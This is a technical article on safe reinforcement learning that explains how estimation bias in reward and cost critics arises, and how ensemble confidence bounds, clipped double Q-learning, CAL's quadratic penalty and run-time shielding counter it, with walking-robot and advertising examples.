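# Safety-First Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Lower Confidence Bounds

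## Learned values, safety costs and why estimates err

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid harm, such as a collision or a fall. Many methods learn to predict the future reward and future safety of each action, then choose actions by weighing the two predictions together. Both predictions are inexact because they come from limited experience. Safety-first methods with confidence bounds therefore use deliberately pessimistic predictions, and they give priority to keeping the safety predictions pessimistic. A recent example is Cholesky-Ordered Projection Q-learning (COP-Q), which Li, Zanger and colleagues introduced in *COP-Q* (2026).

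An agent that always takes the action with the highest learned value will tend to choose actions whose values are overestimated, even if every estimate is right on average. The case for pessimism rests on this bias.

### A robot that should walk fast and stay upright

One example is a two-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking controllers for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in simulation. Training took 15 minutes on a single graphics card, and they then ran trained controllers on the physical robots. In training, the robot earned reward for matching a commanded speed and a small extra reward for every step on which it had not fallen. Each episode (one run from start to finish) ended as soon as the torso touched the ground.

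At each time step the robot is in a state $s$: its joint angles, its speed, the tilt of its torso. It takes an action $a$, here a set of commands to its joints. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. The environment answers with an immediate reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum of future reward after taking that action and following the policy from then on:

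$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\, a_0=a\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

Nobody can compute this expectation directly for a walking robot, so a neural network, the critic, estimates it. The critic learns from a relation between successive steps: the value of an action now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. After each step the algorithm forms a learning target

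$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}(s', a')$$

and adjusts the critic's weights so that its output for $(s,a)$ moves towards $y$. Here $a'$ is the action the policy would take in the new state, and $Q_{\theta'}$ is usually a slowly updated copy of the critic. Only $r$ is a measurement. The rest of the target is itself an estimate, and much of the trouble below starts there.

An on-policy algorithm learns only from data that the current policy has just gathered, then discards it. An off-policy algorithm stores transitions from earlier policies in a replay buffer and reuses them many times, so it needs less new data. This matters for a robot that can break when it falls. However, the critic must use data from older policies to evaluate the actions the current policy tends to choose, and some of those actions may rarely appear in the buffer.

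Most of the off-policy safety methods discussed here build on soft actor-critic, the algorithm of *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) and its fuller companion paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). It trains two kinds of network side by side. The actor is the policy: it outputs a probability distribution over actions, and training pushes it towards actions that the critics rate highly. It also earns a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping its choices random, which stops it from settling too early on one way of walking. The common version has two critics and puts the smaller of their two estimates in the learning target. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025), an application to a simulated goalkeeper, sets out that target, which for a step that does not end the episode reads

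$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\right)$$

with $\alpha$ as the weight on randomness. The minimum is already a piece of pessimism, and it answers the bias that the maximisation of estimates creates.

### Two ways of writing safety down

A second signal, $c$, represents safety and has its own Q-value, $Q_c$, alongside the reward Q-value, $Q_r$. Li, Zanger and colleagues distinguish two forms of the problem.

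Under hard safety, an unsafe event ends the episode. The safety signal is then a reward for survival: the robot in their walking task receives +1 for every step it stays upright, and a fall stops everything. It also earns reward for forward speed and pays for the effort of its motors. The actor maximises the plain sum

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) + Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

A robot that falls here loses its future survival reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that never falls collects a discounted survival reward of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and a fall on the next step loses nearly all of it. Still, adding safety and reward together treats a unit of each as interchangeable, and Li and colleagues point out that the addition by itself gives safety no priority.

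Under soft safety, the episode goes on after an unsafe event, and each event adds to a cost. The robot may incur some cost but not too much. An example is the Safe Velocity benchmark as Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, set it up: every step above a speed threshold costs 1, and the cost limit is 5 for an episode of 1,000 steps. The task becomes a constrained problem,

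$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\right] \le d,$$

where the averages run over the states that the policy visits and the actions it takes there, and $d$ is the cost limit: the largest expected cumulative cost a policy may incur.

The usual way to solve it is to turn the limit into a price. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pose the resulting problem, which in shortened notation reads

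$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}[Q_r^{\pi}] + \lambda\,\bigl(d - \mathbb{E}[Q_c^{\pi}]\bigr).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on safety cost. Training alternates between two steps. The actor improves the policy for the present $\lambda$; then the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ according to how the estimated cost compares with the limit, for instance by

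$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\left(\mathbb{E}[Q_c^{\pi}] - d\right)\right)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Suppose $d = 5$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, and the policy's expected cost is 12. The multiplier rises by 0.7 to 1.2, and a unit of cost now outweighs a unit of reward. If the robot then slows down and its cost falls to 3, the multiplier drops by 0.2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this procedure as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy.

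The cost critic has to be more accurate than the reward critic because the algorithm compares its estimate with a fixed limit. If every reward estimate is 20 too high, the order of the actions is unchanged and the actor still learns the right thing. But if the cost limit is 5, the true cost is 5.2 and the estimate is 4.8, this small error makes the multiplier $\lambda$ fall when it should rise, and the next round of training gives less weight to safety. Wu and colleagues note that the effect is extreme in the idealised problem, where the best $\lambda$ for a given policy is infinite if the estimated cost is above the limit and zero otherwise.

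### Why the errors have a direction

Suppose that in some state the robot can choose among ten actions, and that all ten have a true Q-value of 0. The critic's estimate of each carries an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Taken singly, the estimates are unbiased. The largest of the ten is another matter. It is positive unless all ten errors happen to be negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and its expected value is

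$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le 10} \epsilon_i\right] = 10\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,\varphi(x)\,dx \approx 1.54,$$

a case of the general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. So the chosen action looks worth about one and a half standard deviations more than it is. With two actions the figure would be 0.56, with twenty 1.87. The bias grows with the number of options, though slowly.

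Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect as a main reason why reinforcement learning so often failed once neural networks replaced exact tables of values. They studied Q-learning, an algorithm whose target contains an explicit maximum:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

They showed that if errors are spread uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, a single update over $n$ actions overestimates by at most $\gamma\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average, and reaches this maximum when all the actions are equally good. The bias is zero when the best action is so much better than the rest that their error intervals do not overlap, because the maximum then always picks the right action. They expected large biases in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and small ones in games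 with only a few good moves. Walking looks more like navigation, since a slightly different push from the ankle often makes little difference.

The effect is not specific to neural networks. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it in business decisions, where the project with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint whoever picks it. The expected disappointment shrinks as the gap between the options' true values grows. With three options and errors of standard deviation 1, it is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values lie 1 apart, and 0.07 when they lie 3 apart, according to Smith and Winkler's correction to the paper (2007). The original paper gave only 0.22 for a spacing of 1, so a moderate difference between the options reduces the disappointment much less than it first suggested.

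In reinforcement learning the error also travels. An inflated estimate for the next state becomes part of the target for the present one, which becomes part of the target for the state before it. If every state offered ten equally good actions and every estimate carried fresh noise of standard deviation 1, the standing bias $b$ would have to satisfy

$$b = \gamma\,(b + 1.54),$$

which gives $b \approx 152$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, a hundred times the bias of one step. Real training is kinder than this, because actions differ and noise shrinks as data accumulate. But Thrun and Schwartz did see values run away. In their simulated navigation task, a robot with five actions earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for a collision, so no true value could exceed 1. One of their networks repeatedly produced values 10 or more above the target. Even their most successful method of approximation failed completely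 at a discount factor of 0.98.

A robot's joint commands vary continuously, and an actor-critic method adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate instead of computing a maximum over all commands. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that overestimation bias still appears. They compare two policies made by small updates to the same policy, the first following the learned critic and the second following the true values. The critic's estimate for the first policy is at least as high as for the second, because the first update follows that estimate, but the first policy's true value is no higher. So if the critic does not undervalue the second policy on average, its estimate for the first must be at or above the true value. A critic that starts out unbiased meets this condition.

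Fujimoto and colleagues also measured the effect while the actor-critic algorithm DDPG learned to control two simulated legged robots. They compared its average value estimate over 10,000 states with the returns its policy earned over 1,000 episodes, and the estimates were clearly too high. They were more concerned about the resulting feedback loop than the size of the error at any one update. In this loop, the critic overestimates the value of a poor action, the actor learns to choose that action, and the next targets build on the inflated value.

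### The mirror image in cost

For a cost, the better-looking estimate is the lower one, so the same selection works downwards. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write the inequality as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\min_{a'}\left(Q_c(s',a') + \epsilon\right)\right] \le \min_{a'} Q_c(s',a').$$

Suppose the ten options are now ways of walking, each with a true expected cost of 5 when the limit is 4, so all ten break the limit. If the estimates have noise of standard deviation 1, the lowest of them will be about 3.46 on average, which is below the limit. An algorithm that uses this estimate will lower the multiplier and let the robot speed up.

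The cost critic does not affect the actor while $\lambda$ is zero, so the bias arises only once $\lambda$ is positive and the actor starts favouring actions whose cost is underestimated. The pressure towards underestimates is therefore strongest after a violation, when accurate estimates matter most. Under hard safety, the safety signal is a survival reward that the actor maximises, so the bias is again towards overestimates, which make the robot's gait look steadier than it is.

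Two groups have measured the underestimation directly. Wu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier and a single cost estimate, and periodically ran the current policy for 100 episodes to measure its real discounted cost. On both example tasks, the critic's estimate was far below the measured value, and the policy exceeded the limit. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per check and found consistent underestimation in two other algorithms. One was constrained policy optimisation, an on-policy method that enforces the limit within each update instead of through a penalty. The other adjusts its multiplier with a feedback controller. Because the underestimation also occurs in an on-policy method, stale data in a replay buffer cannot be the whole cause, though Wu and colleagues argue that off-policy learning makes the underestimation worse because its estimates are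 noisier to begin with.

Results on constraint violation are consistent with this picture but are weaker evidence for it. In experiments by Li, Zanger and colleagues, soft actor-critic with one cost critic exceeded the limit on three of four simulated robots in the Safe Velocity task. They attribute this to underestimation, which is plausible, but an overshooting multiplier could produce the same curves. Only comparing estimated with measured cost can distinguish the two explanations.

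Gao and colleagues hold that underestimating cost does more damage than overestimating reward. If the critic overestimates a gait's reward, the robot wastes effort trying it, finds it slow, and the new data correct the estimate. Experience also corrects an underestimated cost, but only after the robot has fallen. The researchers consider it useful to overestimate cost near states that have already proved dangerous, because this keeps the robot away. Elsewhere, it would only discourage exploration.

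### What a group of critics can reveal

If the direction of the error is known, an algorithm can lean against it. It still has to decide how far to lean, and for this it needs some measure of how uncertain each estimate is. The standard device is an ensemble: several critics that learn the same task from different initial weights. In the version of Wu and colleagues, the networks share one architecture and one dataset and differ in nothing else. For $N$ critics, the mean and the spread are

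$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Q_i - \mu\right)^2}.$$

The critics' estimates agree in situations the robot has encountered often, because all of them were fitted to the same outcomes. In situations it has rarely encountered, each critic extrapolates in a way that depends on its starting weights, so the estimates diverge. Suppose five critics estimate the safety cost of a slow shuffle at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and that of a sprint at 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5. Both means are 2, but the standard deviation is 0.06 for the shuffle and 1.14 for the sprint, so an algorithm that penalizes uncertainty will choose the shuffle.

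This spread is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more experience can reduce. A conservative bound shifts the mean towards the worse outcome by a multiple of $\sigma$. *BCPPO* (2026), an on-policy algorithm with an ensemble of cost critics, instead adds the critics' disagreement to the safety penalty and scales the sum by the multiplier $\lambda$. Disagreement then affects the actor only while $\lambda$ is positive. If a policy's average cost stays within the limit long enough for $\lambda$ to reach zero, the policy can enter poorly known regions without any penalty.

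The larger weakness is that agreement among critics is not evidence of accuracy. *CARE-VI* (2026) splits a critic's error into a bias, which comes from finite data and from the limits of the network, and a random fluctuation, which comes from the training process. Write the $i$-th critic as $Q_i = Q + b + e_i$, with $b$ as the part of the error that all critics share and $e_i$ as the part peculiar to each. Then

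$$Q_i - \mu = e_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e_j,$$

and $b$ has dropped out. The five critics that agree on a cost of 2 for the slow shuffle might all be 4 too low, and their spread would still be 0.06.

The critics probably share errors because they learn from the same replay buffer. If a rare kind of fall is missing from the buffer, none of them can learn from it. They often learn from common targets too. Fujimoto and colleagues observed that even a pair of critics meant to check each other is not fully independent, because each draws on the other's estimates and both use the same stored data. Common targets can also turn the selection bias described above into a shared error. If the target for a state is too low because the actor has chosen an action that was underestimated by chance, every critic learns the low value, and they agree on it more closely with more training.

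One remedy is to compare the critics' estimates with measured costs. *SGPC* (2026) addresses the overall offset that a learned cost critic can have, which in effect moves the safety threshold. If all estimates are 2 too low, a limit of 10 works like a limit of 12. The method re-centres the estimates using the average cumulative cost that the robot incurred in the current round of training. This can remove an average offset, but it cannot identify which states cause it. If a critic's estimates are too high on flat ground and too low on stairs, the errors may cancel in the average and remain uncorrected.

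An ensemble of critics should disagree about unfamiliar states, but nothing guarantees it. Networks of the same design, trained on the same data, may extend the same trend into a region where it no longer holds. For example, if a robot has walked only on dry floors, its critics may all agree on the value of a long stride on ice. Li, Kooij and Spaan's algorithm COX-Q uses cost estimates to keep exploration within the cost limit. They acknowledge that it does not effectively control the cost of gathering data where the critics lack data or approximate badly, particularly early in training, which is also when a robot falls most.

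### Uncertainty that more data will not remove

Some uncertainty about how a walk will turn out is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the environment rather than from the critics. When Seo and colleagues trained their robot, the simulator pushed it every 5 to 10 seconds, and every 1 to 3 seconds in the hardest version. The same policy can start twice from the same state, fall once and recover the other time. With more experience, the agent can learn how large this uncertainty is but cannot remove it.

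A Q-value is an average, so it doesn't show how much the cost varies between episodes. Li, Kooij and Spaan write the cumulative cost of an episode as a random variable $Z_c$, with mean $Q_c$. Consider one gait with a cost of exactly 5 in every episode, and another with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 50 in the other. Both have $Q_c = 5$ and satisfy a limit of 5. With enough data, every critic in an ensemble would estimate 5 for both gaits, with a spread close to zero, so neither the constraint on expected cost nor the ensemble would distinguish them.

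Conditional value at risk does. It is the mean of the worst outcomes, for a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of them:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z_c) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes does not exceed. For the worst tenth of episodes, the steady gait has a value of 5 and the erratic one a value of 50. For the worst fifth, the erratic gait comes to 25, since half of those episodes cost 50 and the other half nothing. At $\alpha = 1$ the measure returns to the ordinary mean, and the two gaits tie again. A smaller $\alpha$ means a more cautious agent, and one that needs more data, because it judges by rarer events.

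To estimate this quantity, a critic must learn the distribution of cost, not only its mean. Quantile critics predict evenly spaced quantiles of that distribution, and the average of the highest few approximates the conditional value at risk. An ensemble of quantile critics can also separate two kinds of uncertainty. The spread of quantiles within one critic reflects chance in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty), while differences between critics on the same quantile reflect lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). COX-Q uses such an ensemble to compute a cost bound for each quantile before averaging over the highest-cost quantiles. COP-Q measures only the total uncertainty, which Li, Zanger and colleagues list as a limitation, so a wide spread among its critics does not show whether more training would narrow it.

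## A conservative bound on one value

An ensemble gives every action a mean estimate $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. A conservative bound combines the two by moving the mean some multiple $\beta$ of the spread towards the worse outcome. For reward and survival the worse outcome is the lower one, and for cost it is the higher one:

$$Q^{\text{low}} = \mu - \beta\sigma, \qquad Q_c^{\text{high}} = \mu + \beta\sigma.$$

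The first is the lower confidence bound, and the second is the upper confidence bound. The slow shuffle and the sprint in the earlier example both had a mean cost of 2, with spreads of 0.06 and 1.14. At $\beta = 1$, their upper bounds are 2.06 and 3.14, so only the shuffle meets a cost limit of 3.

Li, Zanger and colleagues tie $\beta$ to a confidence level by assuming that the critics' estimates follow a normal distribution. The interval $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$ then contains about 68% of the estimates at $\beta = 1$ and about 95% at $\beta = 2$. These percentages describe how the estimates scatter around their own mean. They are a poor guide to the distance from the true value when the critics share an error, so they can't be read as the probability that an action is safe. In practice, researchers tune $\beta$.

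### The smaller of two estimates

With two critics and $\beta = 1$, the lower confidence bound is simply the smaller estimate. The mean lies halfway between the two estimates, and each of them lies half their difference away from it:

$$\mu = \frac{Q_1 + Q_2}{2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{|Q_1 - Q_2|}{2},$$

$$\mu - \sigma = \frac{Q_1 + Q_2 - |Q_1 - Q_2|}{2} = \min(Q_1, Q_2).$$

By the same steps, $\mu + \sigma$ is the larger estimate, which is the cautious choice for cost. The equality depends on dividing by the number of critics when computing $\sigma$. Dividing by one less, as statisticians often do, multiplies $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{2}$, so $\beta$ must be about 0.71 to preserve the equality. Li, Zanger and colleagues divide by the full number because the resulting estimate has a smaller mean squared error.

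Fujimoto and colleagues introduced the rule in 2018, before the formula, as clipped double Q-learning. It was meant to fix a weakness in the earlier double Q-learning, where each critic's learning target uses the other's estimate, so a chance error that makes an action's value too high in one critic is absent from the estimate used to score that action. When they applied double Q-learning to actor-critic methods, it reduced overestimation but did not remove it. The two critics were not independent, and in some states the second critic's estimate was even higher than the first's, so swapping them increased the overestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the smaller of the two estimates in the learning target, which is the rule already described for soft actor-critic.

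This target can never exceed the target from the first critic alone. It can be too low, but they accepted this because an actor avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread the error through later updates. They also considered it a benefit that the rule favours states whose value estimates are less noisy, since the minimum of two estimates is lower on average when the estimates are noisier.

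Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates removes only part of the selection bias. In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, whose estimates have independent errors of standard deviation 1, a single critic overestimates the action that looks best by 1.54 on average. If each action has two critics with independent errors and the actor compares the smaller estimates, the average overestimate is still about 0.67. The correction is smaller when the critics share errors. A larger $\beta$ would remove the rest of the bias here, but the right value depends on how many good actions there are and how noisy the estimates are, and both change during training.

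### In the target, in the policy update or at run time

A bound can be part of the learning target, so that the critics learn pessimistic values. It can instead be applied in the policy update, so that the critics learn ordinary values and only the actor and the Lagrange multiplier use the bound. It can also be applied after training, to screen each action just before the robot executes it.

The same margin produces very different amounts of caution in the first two places. Suppose that at every step of a long episode each cost critic picks up a fresh, independent error with standard deviation 0.1, that the bound adds half a standard deviation, and that $\gamma = 0.99$. In the learning target, each step contributes a margin of 0.05 and passes it back to the step before. The accumulated margin $b$ satisfies

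$$b = \gamma\,(b + 0.05), \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = 4.95.$$

If each critic learns from its own earlier estimates and the bound is applied only once, in the policy update, errors from different steps partly cancel within each critic. The spread of the complete estimate is then $0.1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2} \approx 0.71$, and the margin is 0.35. With a cost limit of 5, the margin takes up almost the whole limit in the first design and about 7% in the second. Real errors cancel less because neighbouring states resemble each other. If each critic repeated its own error at every step, the two designs would give the same margin.

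The argument for applying the bound in the learning target is that this counters the bias where it arises, before it passes from one step to the next. Algorithms differ in where they apply the bound. Fujimoto and colleagues' method uses the minimum of its critics' estimates in the target but trains the actor on the first critic alone. COP-Q applies its bound in both the target and the policy update. Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), Wu and colleagues' 2024 method, trains each cost critic on targets from a slowly updated copy of itself and applies the bound only when updating the actor and the multiplier. For the simulated humanoid, however, Wu and colleagues note in their code documentation that they found it more effective to build the conservatism into the cost critics' learning. No general rule has emerged, and the right choice seems to depend on the task.

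### Screening actions before the robot executes them

A run-time filter is useful when training can no longer change the policy. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose network weights stay fixed after training. The agent adapts to a new task by taking the record of its earlier episodes as input. It may run into obstacles in places that training did not cover, so its learned behavior alone is poor protection.

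The filter compares two quantities. One is the remaining budget $B$, the cost limit minus the cost already incurred in the episode. The other is the expected future cost of a candidate action, for which the filter takes the highest estimate among the $M$ cost critics:

$$b(a) = B - \max_{i \le M} Q_{c,i}(a).$$

A negative $b(a)$ means that at least one critic predicts that the action will exceed the budget. With two critics, the maximum equals the upper bound $\mu + \beta\sigma$ at $\beta = 1$. Adding critics makes the maximum more conservative. For independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the expected maximum is 0.56 above the mean for two critics and 1.54 above it for ten. For a fixed $\beta$, the bound $\mu + \beta\sigma$ depends less strongly on the size of the ensemble.

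A hard version of the filter discards every action with a negative $b(a)$ and, if none is left, takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. Kwon and colleagues prefer a soft version, because a small critic error near the threshold can flip a hard decision. For continuous actions, the soft version draws eight candidates from the policy and gives each a weight that falls exponentially with the amount by which its predicted cost exceeds the budget. With just three candidates, a budget of 3, and highest cost estimates of 2, 4 and 6, the weights are $1$, $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. The filter then picks the action within the budget about 71% of the time and one of the other two 29% of the time. Because the exponent contains the raw cost, the same filter is stricter in a task that counts cost in larger numbers.

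Kwon and colleagues tested the filtered agent on five benchmarks against SCARED, the same kind of agent without a filter. On a speed-limited four-legged robot, the filter reduced mean cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised return from 247.8 to 324.4. On a simulated two-legged runner, cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but return also fell, from 252.8 to 154.3. The model that predicts the next state was less accurate on this task than on the other four. In two navigation tasks, the filtered agent had a higher cost than the unfiltered one at first, and a lower cost only from the second or third episode. When they varied the budget, violations occurred mostly at budgets near zero, where any small estimation error is enough to cause one. Because they compared the whole filter with no filter, the results don't show how much of the gain comes from using the highest estimate rather than the mean.

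They also prove that the margin at the next step is at least the current margin minus two error terms, one for the critic and one for the next-state prediction. They acknowledge that this does not make an episode safe, since the soft filter may still choose an action with a negative margin.

A bound can also rank candidates instead of screening them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one this way in *GEM*, for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions out. Their agent proposes up to 1,024 actions, scores each by the critic ensemble's mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and executes the one with the highest score. Searching more candidates strengthens the selection bias. The highest-scoring of a thousand equally good actions is overestimated by about 3.2 standard deviations, roughly twice the figure for ten. The standard-deviation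 penalty counteracts this only where the critics disagree, so *GEM* adds a second term that favours actions resembling those in the dataset.

### Conservative Augmented Lagrangian

CAL is the most complete example of bounding a single value during training. It starts from soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier. Wu and colleagues found that this plain method's cost estimates were far below the measured costs on two tasks. In PointButton2, a simulated robot must reach the right button among fixed and moving obstacles. In the other task, a one-legged robot hops forward and incurs a cost equal to its speed.

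Their first change is to replace the cost estimate with an upper bound,

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \mu_c(s,a) + k\,\sigma_c(s,a),$$

where $k$ plays the part of $\beta$. The actor and the multiplier both use it. The ensemble has four cost critics for the speed-limited robots and six for the navigation tasks, and $k$ is 0.5 everywhere except on one task, where it is 0.8.

#### Why small errors near the limit matter

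As the earlier example with a limit of 5 showed, a small underestimate of the cost near the limit lowers the multiplier when it should rise. The multiplier adds up the difference between the estimated cost and the limit over many updates, so a persistent error does not average out. If the estimate is always 0.4 too low, the multiplier stops changing only when the estimate equals the limit, and the true cost is then 0.4 above the limit.

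The upper bound changes which mistake is likely. In that example the true cost was 5.2 and the estimate 4.8. If 4.8 is the critics' mean, their spread is 1 and $k = 0.5$, the bound is 5.3, and the multiplier rises as it should. But if the true cost is 4.8 and the mean estimate is exactly right, the bound is again 5.3 and the multiplier rises again, this time needlessly. With the bound in place, the multiplier settles where

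$$\mu_c = d - k\sigma_c,$$

which is 4.5 in this example. In effect the algorithm works with a stricter limit, and the strictness varies with the critics' disagreement.

#### The quadratic penalty

A multiplier that adds up past errors reacts late. It keeps growing while the policy exceeds the limit, so it is still large when the cost comes down to the limit, and the policy keeps cutting cost after it should stop. The multiplier then shrinks, again too late, and the cost climbs back over the limit.

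CAL steadies this cycle with the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique of constrained optimisation. Write $g = \mathbb{E}[Q_c^{\text{UCB}}] - d$ for the amount by which the bound exceeds the limit, and $\rho$ for the strength of the penalty. The actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_r] - \lambda g - \frac{\rho}{2}\,g^2$$

as long as $\lambda + \rho g$ is positive, and otherwise the reward alone. The slope of this expression shows what the extra term does. The weight on cost is no longer $\lambda$ but

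$$\tilde\lambda = \max(0,\; \lambda + \rho g).$$

With $\lambda = 5$ and $\rho = 10$, a bound 0.3 above the limit immediately raises the weight to 8. A bound 0.3 below the limit lowers it to 2, and at 0.5 or more below the limit, the weight is zero. The multiplier alone may take hundreds of updates to change this much. The penalty is zero when the bound equals the limit, so under a common assumption it does not change the solution.

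Wu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\rho$, the policy and the multiplier change less and less as training continues near a local optimum. The proof treats training as a continuous process and applies only in some neighbourhood of the optimum. It also concerns the problem as the critics estimate it, so if the bound is below the true cost, the penalty will stabilise the policy at the wrong point.

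#### What the experiments showed

Wu and colleagues varied $k$ from 0 to 2 on three tasks. With $k = 0$, which uses only the ensemble mean, violations became much more frequent. On PointButton2 and CarButton1, a similar navigation task with a car-like robot, the policy still exceeded the limit at the end of training. Larger values of $k$ generally lowered the cost, but too large a $k$ limited the reward. This is good evidence that the margin itself matters, since the ensemble and the penalty were present throughout.

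Removing the penalty produced severe oscillations that hurt both reward and safety, and an excessive penalty slowed the growth of reward. In a separate comparison on PointButton2 and the hopping robot, CAL with $k = 0.5$ exceeded the limit less during training than the bound without the penalty at $k = 2$. A steadier multiplier can thus partly replace a larger margin. More critics generally meant lower cost, though the effect was small on the easier tasks.

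The bound did not hold early in training on PointButton2, where it was not above the measured cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task and therefore hard to learn. Critics trained on few collisions can all predict a cost near zero, which makes the margin small when the robot has learned the least.

Across nine benchmark tasks with six random seeds each, CAL needed 100,000 to 500,000 steps to learn what the on-policy methods of the time took up to 5 million steps to learn, and none of those methods met the limit on every task. CAL also updates its networks about 20 times per step of experience, far more often than the off-policy methods it was compared with did by default. When Wu and colleagues gave those off-policy methods more updates on two tasks, reward improved but constraint satisfaction did not. One caveat is that CAL was tuned by task, with a penalty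 strength of 10 on most tasks, 100 on one and 1,000 on two.

These results date from 2024. Later methods adopted parts of CAL, and COP-Q uses CAL's quadratic penalty for soft safety. MICE (Gao et al., 2025) instead overestimates cost near known dangers. MICE is on-policy, but Li, Kooij and Spaan think the idea can transfer to off-policy learning.

### Four weeks of advertising

Wu and colleagues also ran CAL on a commercial advertising platform. The policy sets bids for advertising slots, and its reward is the total that advertisers pay. The constraint is that each advertiser must earn at least a target return on its spending. The four-week test covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bids. The policy could change only once a week, so a bad one stayed in use until the next update. The researchers switched each advertiser among the competing policies to even out differences between advertisers.

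The comparison included three off-policy methods and one on-policy method. Among the off-policy methods, SAC-PIDLag adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller, WCSAC constrains the worst outcomes instead of the average, and CVPO separates the search for a better policy from the multiplier update. The on-policy method, CUP, corrects the policy towards the constraint after each improvement step. Each cell gives payments, in normalised units, and the rate at which the method missed the return target.

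| Week | CAL | CUP | CVPO | SAC-PIDLag | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 656.31 / 30.55% | 433.33 / 31.86% | 374.38 / 31.66% | 367.82 / 32.30% | 270.23 / 30.43% |
| 2 | 372.51 / 23.04% | 116.89 / 22.63% | 92.23 / 23.44% | 105.12 / 25.77% | 96.38 / 25.51% |
| 3 | 208.65 / 18.15% | 59.47 / 20.88% | 25.20 / 21.38% | 29.71 / 23.12% | 0 / 22.57% |
| 4 | 226.37 / 17.26% | 95.80 / 19.50% | 51.06 / 20.52% | 58.22 / 23.07% | 25.61 / 22.70% |

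CAL earned the highest payments every week. Its violation rate was the lowest only in weeks 3 and 4; WCSAC did slightly better in week 1 and CUP in week 2. Wu and colleagues call the rate relatively low, which is fair as a comparison, but 17% in the best week is far from satisfying the constraint. WCSAC's payment of zero in week 3 suggests that the normalisation shifted the zero point. If it did, one cannot conclude from the table that CAL earned two or three times as much as another method.

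The test also does not isolate the effect of the bound, because it included no version of CAL without one. The task required replacing the constraint on expected cost with one on the ratio of payments to revenue. The test is evidence that the whole system can run at commercial scale.

### The policies that a bound rules out

An upper bound on cost has a price that Wu and colleagues state themselves. If the bound is always at least the true cost, every policy that satisfies the bounded constraint also satisfies the real one, but the reverse fails:

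$$\{\pi : \mathbb{E}[Q_c^{\text{UCB}}] \le d\} \subseteq \{\pi : \mathbb{E}[Q_c^{\pi}] \le d\}.$$

The excluded policies are often the best ones, because speed and cost tend to rise together and the fastest permissible gait lies close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and a fast gait has a true cost of 4.6. If the critics' mean is right and their spread is 1, the bound at $k = 0.5$ is 5.1, and the algorithm steers away from a gait that is allowed. A robot that avoids the fast gait collects no data on it, so the critics may go on disagreeing about it indefinitely. Fujimoto and colleagues' defence of pessimism, that an actor simply avoids undervalued actions, therefore doesn't help here.

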